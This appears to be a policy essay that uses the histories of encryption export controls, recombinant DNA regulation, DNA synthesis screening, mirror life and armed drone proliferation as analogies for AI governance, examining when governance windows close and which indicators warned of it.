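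average time = 2^(*n* − 1) ÷ keys tested per second

| Key length | At a million keys a second | At 88 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 6 days | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 1,100 years | 5 days |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10^24 years | 6 × 10^19 years |

About 120 workstations came close to the first speed in 1995, and a single purpose-built machine reached the second in 1998.

An export limit on key length had to satisfy two conditions, much like the threshold for supercomputers. It had to allow keys long enough for customers to trust but short enough for an intelligence agency to break.

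### Warnings from 1991 to 1996

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991, and friends uploaded it for him. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he asked one of them to label a posting "US only", not knowing that the label had little effect on where the network sent it. Fifteen months later, volunteers from around the world had helped him produce a new version in about ten languages. Federal prosecutors investigated him over the export of PGP, though a conviction would not have removed the copies already in circulation. They dropped the case in January 1996 and would not say why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*.

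*PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021) recounts a conversation between Zimmermann and Robert Morris, who had retired from the National Security Agency (NSA). Morris said the agency had worried that PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, would teach many people to write encryption software. This account is second-hand and decades old. If it is accurate, the NSA was paying attention to the spread of skills, which comes before the spread of products.

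The government's main alternative to weak keys was the Clipper chip, announced in 1993. The chip used 80-bit keys, but officials would hold copies of them that investigators could obtain with legal authorisation. If everyone had adopted it, strong encryption could have spread without ending wiretaps. Companies and users resisted it, and the National Research Council blamed this partly on the government's habit of setting standards without regard to what the market would accept.

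In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, announced in *SSL challenge -- broken* that he had decrypted a message sent with the exportable version of Netscape's web browser. Finding the 40-bit key took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one $83,000 computer.

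That month a group of cryptographers published *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), which estimated the cost of such attacks. By their estimates, a hacker with a $400 circuit board could find a 40-bit key in about five hours. The same hacker would need 38 years to find a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard since 1977. But a company with $300,000 could find one in 19 days with off-the-shelf chips, or in three hours with custom ones. Encrypting with a 128-bit key took hardly more computing than with a 40-bit key, so users gained almost nothing from the shorter keys.

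Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, so a key loses one bit of protection in that time and about 14 bits in 20 years. By their figures, a customer who feared a company with $10 million to spend needed a 70-bit key for immediate protection and an 84-bit key to stay safe for 20 years. A 75-bit key would have kept out an intelligence agency with $300 million. No export limit could have satisfied both the agency and a customer who wanted 20 years of protection, however often officials raised it, though customers with short-lived secrets were easier to accommodate.

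The same figures show that a smooth trend can mislead. A $200 programmable chip tested keys 1,000 times as fast as a personal computer at about a tenth of the cost, a 10,000-fold gain per dollar, equal to about 20 years of ordinary progress. Someone who tracked only the price of personal computers would have expected DES to last far longer than it did.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for an industry that wanted looser controls, supported the meeting that produced these estimates, but anyone could check the arithmetic.

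A National Research Council committee took a more cautious view in May 1996. It thought that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and that the government might have "only a relatively small window of time" to influence it. The committee advised relaxing the controls without abolishing them, to give intelligence agencies time to adjust. It said products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export because DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade.

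### From the 1996 order to liberalisation

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that encryption products be exempt from the foreign availability test once they moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list (*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, 1996). The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but no longer had to.

The order gave two reasons: exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and officials could not discuss the evidence in public or in court without revealing secrets. The first reason has some merit. If most foreigners use whatever encryption comes with their American software, a strong foreign product that few of them install barely hinders an intelligence agency. But the order also meant that no amount of evidence about foreign products could force the government to lift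 the control.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, a rule published on 30 December 1996, moved encryption products off that list. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, for two years companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans to develop products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key.

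In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, announced that its machine for breaking DES had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. EFF had built the machine in less than a year for under $250,000. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. The 56-hour search was faster than average because the machine, testing 88 billion keys a second, found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) put its average at 4.5 days. In January 1999, the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers found a key in less than 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

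Blaze and his co-authors had therefore greatly overestimated the speed of custom chips at that price, but they were right that a small organisation could afford to break DES. US officials had been saying that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to decrypt one message.

EFF published the machine's design only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime. Officials had made the same distinction in 1994, when they allowed the export of a textbook containing complete encryption programs but required a licence to export the same programs on a diskette.

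Courts were sceptical of the distinction. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to post his encryption program online, argued that the licence requirement violated his freedom of speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that the rules amounted to licensing before publication. She compared source code to a mathematician's equations and called it "text intended for human understanding", according to the RCFP's *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes that the court did not extend this to all software. The court withdrew the opinion later that year, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so the ruling never became a settled precedent. In April 2000 another appeals court,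 in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. By then the government had changed the rules, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court.

The most thorough count of foreign products came out in June 1999. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

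On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would give up most of the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the change into effect on 14 January. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to private buyers in almost every country, usually after a technical review. Programmers could post open source code if they told the government where it was. The government also kept some narrower controls. Sales to foreign governments generally still needed a licence, though a later rule lifted this requirement for the European Union and eight other countries. The embargo on states such as Iran and North Korea stayed in place.

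### How much warning the signals gave

Measured against January 2000, the signals have very different lead times:

| Signal | Date | Time before the new rule | Kind of indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of PGP | June 1991 | 8 years 7 months | Coincident, for keeping strong encryption from determined users |
| Public break of a 40-bit key | August 1995 | 4 years 5 months | Coincident for 40-bit limits, leading for 56-bit ones |
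| Key-length estimates | January 1996 | 4 years | Lagging for 40-bit limits, leading for 56-bit ones |
| National Research Council report | May 1996 | 3 years 8 months | Leading, for control of mass-market products |
| EFF's machine | July 1998 | 1 year 6 months | Coincident for 56-bit limits |
| Bernstein ruling | May 1999 | 8 months | Leading, for licences to publish source code |
| Survey of foreign products | June 1999 | 7 months | Lagging for determined users |

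The lead times in the third column are measured to January 2000, when officials gave up on the control. It may have stopped working years earlier or later. PGP appears to give the longest warning, but it was what the control was meant to prevent. There was never much of a window for major powers, because they developed their own encryption.

The best leading indicator was the falling cost of a key search. The 1996 estimates predicted the failure of DES two and a half years in advance, and according to Dr. Dobb's Journal, predictions from as far back as the late 1970s had been "dead-on". To make such a forecast, analysts need little more than the price of a chip, its speed and the number of possible keys.

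Officials seem to have responded to public demonstrations more than to forecasts. They allowed 56-bit exports about 16 months after the first public break of a 40-bit key, and exports with keys of any length 18 months after EFF broke DES. Two cases don't prove a pattern, and commercial pressure was growing throughout. But if a decision took about a year and a half, the 1996 estimates left enough time to replace the 56-bit limit before it failed. Officials instead adopted that limit almost a year after the estimates came out.

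The surveys were weaker evidence, partly because they counted a program with ten users the same as one with ten million. A National Research Council committee noted that the company behind the earlier surveys had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found obvious flaws. One British product, for example, accepted single-character keys. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average, which is consistent with the committee's view because it doubted that American stand-alone products were better.

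In 2016, Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar counted 865 encryption products worldwide, 546 of them from outside the United States. That is fewer foreign products than were counted in 1999, although far more people were using strong encryption by 2016. The two counts probably differ because of their search methods and the products they included.

### Did the controls still work?

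When critics of the controls cited PGP, the government could reasonably reply that most people didn't install a separate encryption program. They used the encryption that came with their browser or word processor, and American companies dominated the market for those products. In January 1996 a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software that included encryption. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide to a "nontrivial" extent.

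It is hard to say how much the export controls slowed the spread of encryption. Americans, who could legally buy encryption of any strength, also seldom used it, so lack of interest explains part of the delay. But the United States is a poor comparison, because the export rules weakened products there too. Netscape offered a free 40-bit browser for download and sold a stronger one in shops, and most Americans downloaded the free one. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that customers could replace, though many would not bother.

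The retail version of Netscape's browser already offered 128-bit encryption by early 1996, but companies could not sell such products freely abroad until January 2000. The controls may therefore have delayed strong encryption in browsers abroad by roughly four years. Delay was the policy's purpose, so this was a substantial success, and almost all of it came after PGP had spread around the world.

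Tracking a few foreign companies that built strong encryption into products people wanted for other reasons would have given officials a better warning about this part of the policy than counting 805 products. The German company Brokat was one example. A government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1998 that Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Four years earlier, the company had barely existed.

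The delay also did harm. The council's committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's support office in China and apparently copied its files. Export restrictions had made the files hard to encrypt because a Chinese company owned the site.

Some of the damage from the export rules outlasted them. The rules had also restricted the keys that computers use to agree on a shared secret, commonly to 512 bits. (These keys have to be much longer than the keys that encrypt the data itself to provide the same security.) Software makers left the weak option in their products for compatibility, and in 2015, 15 years after the rules ended, researchers demonstrated two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and servers into using it.

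### Encryption and AI weights

Encryption software and AI model weights are most alike in how easily they can be copied. The National Research Council observed that a disk with encryption software looks like any other disk, and that one copy taken abroad can be used to make an unlimited number of others. The same is true of a file of weights. In both cases, officials also wrote a fixed number into the rules (40 bits for encryption, 10^25 operations for AI), and cheaper computing made it obsolete.

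Cheaper computing had the opposite effect on encryption from the one it has on AI. In the 1990s it made the weak products that the government allowed insecure, so customers demanded strong ones, which had always been cheap to make. With AI, it puts the restricted capability itself within reach of more people. The encryption record shows that a cost trend can be forecast well, but forecasts of AI capability may not be as good, because nobody has a formula like 2^*n* for what a model will be able to do.

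Production costs differ even more. Zimmermann wrote most of PGP in six months and missed five mortgage payments doing it, while a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Encryption also had no chokepoint comparable to advanced chips. A good encryption method stays good for decades, whereas better AI models appear within months, so a government that loses control of one model can still benefit from controlling the next.

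The delay in default use of strong encryption is the best evidence in favour of the controls, but it applies poorly to AI misuse, where the main concern is a determined minority. An intelligence agency that reads foreign traffic benefits from every ordinary person who uses weak encryption, even if a determined minority uses strong encryption.

The speech cases may also carry over only in part. Fletcher's reasoning relied on people being able to read source code, and nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way. Training code and research papers are much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish. If courts followed her reasoning, a ban on publishing better training methods, which Barnett's plan would probably require, could be harder to defend than a ban on publishing the weights.

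## Recombinant DNA after 1974

Recombinant DNA work needed a laboratory, trained staff and living materials. Most of the Americans who did this work also depended on one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Officials therefore had a better chance of controlling it than they had of controlling encryption software, which anyone with a computer could copy.

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the basic procedure, which scientists first reported in 1972. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. Researchers cut plasmids open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, and mix them with pieces of DNA from another species. Some plasmids close again with a foreign piece inside. The researchers put these into bacteria,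 which copy the foreign DNA every time they divide. The foreign DNA makes up less than a thousandth of a bacterium's DNA, but it can be enough to make the bacterium produce human insulin.

### From the pause to the guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes this episode and what followed. Fredrickson was director of NIH when it wrote its rules for recombinant DNA research.

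At first, few people had the skill to join DNA this way. That changed in 1972, when Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, found that a new enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. In July 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Many scientists protested and nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

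The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, with four or five votes against, that most of the work could resume under safeguards. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that were based on the scientists' recommendations but stricter, according to the record of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the others to levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that would probably die outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, required *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example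 by making it sensitive to sunlight.

Breaking the rules could cost a university its NIH grants. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines too, but they did not bind private companies.

### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA, according to Talbot. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland also made the guidelines legally binding.

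Congress came close to doing the same for the whole country. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all recombinant DNA research and asked for new legislation. Members introduced 16 bills that year. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that two of them got through committee, one in each house, but neither reached a floor vote.

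The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, gives three reasons why the bills to regulate recombinant DNA research failed in its report *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). NIH had broadened its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, scientists had begun to think the risks were smaller than they had feared, and scientists lobbied hard against the stricter bills. Scientists also circulated reassuring findings as soon as they had them, sometimes in draft. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg, who had led the call for restraint, told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

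### Why the rules loosened

NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and repeatedly after that. In July 1981 it exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, which had been the host in about 80% of studies. By then, researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment.

The main scientific reason was that experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Other research suggested that genes sometimes cross between higher and lower forms of life in nature, so the technique was less novel than people had assumed. In 1983 Talbot wrote that scientists had produced millions of recombinant organisms without any demonstrated harm.

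The evidence on K-12 is probably enough to explain most of the relaxation, but not its speed or full extent. NIH published its first plan for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after it had begun to relax the rules. The Falmouth conclusion covered only K-12, but the November 1980 revision also lowered containment for other hosts. Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) calls these changes a dismantling of the controls, and examines the interests of industry and universities alongside the debate about hazards.

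### The indicators as they stood

Meanwhile, the technology was spreading quickly by every available measure:

| Indicator | Early sign | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | About 150 scientists at Asilomar in 1975 | Thousands of laboratories by 1983 |
| Materials | Researchers shared EcoRI soon after its discovery in 1972 | Suppliers sold everything the basic experiment needed |
| Patents | Stanford applied for one in November 1974 | The Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms in 1980 |
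| Companies | Staff of Merck, General Electric and Searle attended Asilomar | Genentech was founded in 1976 |
| Work outside federal funding | In June 1976 companies hesitated to commit to the guidelines | NIH's committee reviewed large-scale industrial projects from September 1979 |

The patent application was the earliest sign of commercial interest. Stanford filed it during the pause, more than two years before federal agencies asked Congress for a law. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg already knew about the plan to patent the technique. But US patent applications were confidential at the time, so most officials could not have used this signal. By the time critics were writing about the commercial race, General Electric held three patents, according to Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*.

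Company scientists attended the Asilomar meeting a year before Genentech existed, a clear sign that rules tied to federal grants would soon leave out important work. A Stanford student's 1969 research proposal was an even earlier sign. It suggested using bacteria to manufacture human hormones, but nobody had yet shown that this would work.

The number of laboratories is harder to use as an indicator because the government stopped collecting much of the information. In 1976 a federal office had to review every permitted experiment before it began. From November 1980, about 97% of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review. As with supercomputers, relaxing controls also made the technology harder to track. If someone had discovered a serious hazard in 1982, officials would first have had to find out which laboratories were doing the work.

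### Did a window close?

The fear of dangerous organisms was largely mistaken. Whether the government was losing its ability to control the research is a separate question, and the answer depends on which measure is used.

Control through research grants survived, although the spread of companies and enzymes in 1976 might have suggested that it would collapse within a few years. In February 1982, NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 for a proposal that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and parts of the Asilomar agreement were still in force in 1990.

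The window for a voluntary pause on selected experiments did close. Berg and his colleagues could arrange a pause in 1974 because they knew most of the people involved. By 1983 thousands of laboratories were using recombinant DNA, and another pause organised by letter would probably have failed, although few people by then wanted one.

The hardest case is a binding law for companies. People noticed that this window was closing during the argument over university laboratories. In May 1979 NIH's committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support mandatory rules for institutions without NIH funding. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, chose a voluntary scheme instead. A 1980 Senate bill would have required companies to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

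A law also remained feasible. Towns and states had already passed their own, and federal laws on drugs, pollution and product safety covered much of what the industry would sell. The political will, or what Kingdon would call the policy window, disappeared in 1977 and 1978. The case is therefore best described as legislators declining to use an open governance window.

The growth of industry did make it less likely that they would change their minds. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that Berg thought the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. Foreign competition also mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that two European groups gained a head start of about a year while US rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. Because nobody later tried to impose strict rules on the industry, there is no way to tell how difficult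 that would have become. Anyone counting false alarms should count each governance option separately, since recombinant DNA provides both a false alarm and a real closing.

### Voluntary rules for companies

Under the voluntary scheme, NIH could not penalise a company or make it reveal trade secrets. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because it gave companies official approval without any authority behind it. The committee had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, although by then it had been reviewing large-scale production for more than a year.

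Companies nevertheless seem to have followed the guidelines. They feared lawsuits and new legislation, and drug makers already needed clean facilities to keep their products pure. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies broke the rules, but there was so little inspection that it might have missed violations.

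Some known breaches happened where the rules were binding, including one that Yi describes at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. A journalist who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found sloppy procedures and young researchers who thought it almost fashionable not to know the NIH rules. Binding rules therefore do not guarantee compliance, and voluntary rules may work for a while if companies expect something worse to replace them.

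### Berg and his critics

Berg thought Asilomar was a success. In his account, scientists won the public's trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work, and the journalists at the meeting kept it from looking like a secret deal. The guidelines could also change quickly as evidence came in, which is much harder with a statute. Berg and Baltimore believed the meeting could reach agreement only because it kept to scientific questions.

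The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky criticised that restriction. The organisers had excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the discussion, and most of the people deciding about the risks wanted the research to continue. One working group disagreed with the final recommendations, but the organisers would not publish its view at length. Krimsky suggests they feared that visible disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control. An activist group, Science for the People, sent the meeting an open letter demanding public participation, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

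Both accounts are plausible. A small meeting of specialists could agree on rules in four days, and it could also leave out questions its members preferred not to face, such as who would regulate companies. However, the Cambridge board weakens the argument that technical decisions had to stay with scientists. Its members started with no knowledge of the subject, listened to both sides and reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH. They took several months, which would have been too slow for an emergency but was faster than Congress.

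It is also unclear how well the Asilomar process would have coped with a real danger. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake, and Berg saw the same tendency in others. Grace thinks the participants might not have stopped a large part of their field over a moderate risk that they could not prove. Asilomar is therefore only weak evidence that scientists can give up a valuable technology, although it is good evidence that they can agree to a short pause.

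### What made restraint possible

The field was small. Berg chose the final list of people to invite to Asilomar himself, and a scientist who ignored the pause would have had to face colleagues who had respected it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, because there are more researchers, more competition and more commercial pressure.

The later guidelines were effective because NIH was the dominant funder. That can't explain the pause, which scientists observed before NIH had any rules to enforce. But pausing for seven months was much easier than working for years in expensive laboratories, so the threat of losing grants probably mattered more as time went on.

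Controlling access to specialised materials offered only limited protection. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share potentially hazardous hybrid viruses unless recipients agreed to take precautions. NIH later approved a written agreement requiring this, but some researchers did not comply. The restriction enzyme EcoRI also spread quickly because scientists normally shared useful materials. Biological containment was more durable because it relied on weakened strains, which stayed weak even if a laboratory was careless.

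Most of the conditions that made recombinant DNA easier to govern in 1974 have gone. School students now do recombinant DNA experiments, companies sell the materials, and private investors pay for much of the work. NIH can still set rules for the people it funds. The builders of the largest AI models don't depend on any comparable public funder, so governments would need another way to influence them.

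### DNA synthesis as a later chokepoint

Genentech won the insulin race with an artificial gene, which chemists assembled from its parts. Researchers can now order DNA made in much the same way by sending a sequence to a synthesis company. These companies are a new chokepoint because they can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping it.

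In 2024 the White House published a framework under which recipients of federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Like the guidelines of 1976, it relied on federal funding and so did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring screening by law.

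Desktop synthesisers could weaken the chokepoint further by letting customers make DNA in their own laboratories, without an outside company handling each order. Manufacturers can build screening into the machines or require them to check sequences online, but they must then stop owners from disabling the check. Most desktop machines make only short pieces of DNA, which users must join to build a whole gene or virus.

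The length of DNA that desktop machines can make accurately is a useful leading indicator, as is the number of these machines sold without built-in screening. The share of ordinary orders that companies screen is less informative, because it could stay high while dangerous work moved to desktop machines.

### Giving up mirror life in advance

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have both reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

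In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. They thought the ability to create one was at least a decade away, but asked funders not to support work with that goal. Some of them had previously hoped to build mirror cells themselves.

This proposal comes at a much earlier stage of the technology's development than the Berg letter, which followed the first successful experiments. No company sells mirror bacteria and no patient depends on them, so few people would lose anything if scientists gave them up now. In Collingridge's terms, change is still easy, and the scientists believe they can foresee enough of the harm to act. But their case rests on reasoning about an organism nobody can safely test. The fears about *E. coli* K-12 also seemed reasonable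 until researchers studied it more closely.

It will be difficult to decide where mirror-life research should stop. Mirror-image proteins may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without creating anything alive. A working mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) would be a much larger step towards a living mirror organism. Assembling an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts would be another large step, because the same methods might then work with mirror-image parts. Either achievement would be a visible warning to funders and governments before the first mirror cell existed.

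## Armed and commercial drones

Governments agreed to restrict exports of large drones in 1987, 14 years before the United States put missiles on one. The agreement did not bind every country that would later make such drones, and it barely covered the small ones that people now build from consumer parts. Large and small drones therefore had separate governance windows, which closed at different times and for different reasons.

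### The missile rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains how it limits drone exports. Category I includes any drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members should nearly always refuse to export these. Category II includes drones that fly as far with a smaller load, and members have more freedom to export them.

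Drones came under missile rules because most military drones of 1987 were practice targets or short-range reconnaissance aircraft. The payload limit suits a nuclear warhead better than the weapons drones carry today, since a guided bomb of 20 or 30 kg can destroy a tank. Turkey belongs to the regime, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, well below the Category I threshold.

The United States turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. All four bought Chinese drones instead, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). China says it follows the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime and that its export models fall just below Category I. But it is not a member, and it attaches fewer conditions to how buyers use the drones.

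### Counting the owners

Before 2011, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries got them by 2019, and 11 of those bought them from China. In the same period, the United States exported armed drones to one country, France.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK has kept a count since then. Its latest update, *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* (2026), covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which can fly for many hours and return to base.

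| Date | States with armed drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 2019 | 21 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Start of 2021 | 20 | Drone Wars UK |
| May 2022 | 26 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2023 | 34 | Drone Wars UK |
| End of 2023 | 43 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK |
| November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

The small drop between 2019 and 2021 probably comes from the change of source. Turkish exports account for most of the surge that followed. By March 2025, 23 of the 48 owners had got their first armed drones from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) attributes the TB2's success to its record in several wars and to a price or performance that rivals generally could not match. Iran has supplied armed drones to Russia and to warring parties in Ethiopia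 and Sudan.

The number of owners of armed drones rose by 23 in the three years to the end of 2023 and by only 11 in the next three. Drone Wars UK suggests that the Turkish manufacturer Baykar may have reached its production limit, that most states that can afford the drones may already have bought them, or that some buyers are waiting to see whether cheaper one-way attack drones serve them better. None of these explanations involves export controls, so the slowdown is not evidence that the window for governance has reopened.

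### Washington relaxes its own rule

In 2017 the United States first asked the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to loosen the rules for drones. In July 2020, without their agreement, it announced that it would treat some Category I drones slower than 800 km an hour as the less restricted Category II. The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official told Reuters the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China. The change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

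The US drive to export drones continued in 2026, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026), but it may have come too late to win back many of the customers Washington once refused. The State Department approved the sale of armed Reapers to the Emirates in 2020, but the next administration paused it, and by September 2022 Turkey had reportedly delivered 20 TB2s to the Emirates. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists Chinese drones and a contract for Turkish ones for Saudi Arabia, but no American drones.

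Some critics think the restrictions helped create the competition. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the missile regime supported China's entry into the market. Critics of American chip controls say much the same about Huawei. The argument is stronger for drones, because the buyers who were refused were rich, wanted drones immediately and found a seller that already had them.

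### What the statistical studies found

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic dataset on the spread of armed and unarmed drones. They asked whether countries acquire drones because they have more reason to want them or because they are better able to get them, and found that both mattered. Countries that faced security threats were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity affected which kinds they obtained.

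A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), examined only armed drones, testing what made countries pursue and obtain them from 1994 to 2019. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. In their 2020 article, the researchers found non-democracies more than eight times as likely to acquire them between 2011 and 2019. They attribute this shift to China's arrival as an exporter, which removed an obstacle that non-democracies had faced more than democracies had. Countries seeking higher international status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

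The earlier null result is weak evidence, since only three countries had armed drones before 2011 and there was little variation to explain. Demand may also have changed around that year, as new wars began in Libya, Syria and Yemen. The four refusals make the supply explanation more convincing than the regression alone would, because particular governments asked one supplier, were refused, and then bought from another.

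Armed drone exports may no longer skew towards non-democracies. Turkey's customers since 2020 include Poland, Romania, Albania and Croatia as well as Mali and Burkina Faso. If who gets the technology depends on a new supplier's politics, data on Chinese sales are a poor guide to who buys from Turkey.

### Small drones and consumer parts

A small quadcopter needs four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio link and a flight controller, which is a circuit board that reads motion sensors and corrects each motor's speed many times a second. The smartphone industry made good sensors, cameras and batteries cheap. Volunteers wrote much of the flight software, and anyone can download and modify programs such as ArduPilot and Betaflight for free.

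Commercial drones carry a few kilograms at most over a few tens of kilometres, so the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits do not cover them. They cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, compared with several million for a military helicopter, according to *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025). A control strict enough to keep them from armed groups would also have kept them from farmers, surveyors and film crews.

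During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades and small bombs from commercial drones. Other groups soon learned to build their own. The Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began making them and carried out its first drone attack in 2019. In Myanmar, an engineer working in a cave for rebels has made drones with a 3-D printer, parts from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms.

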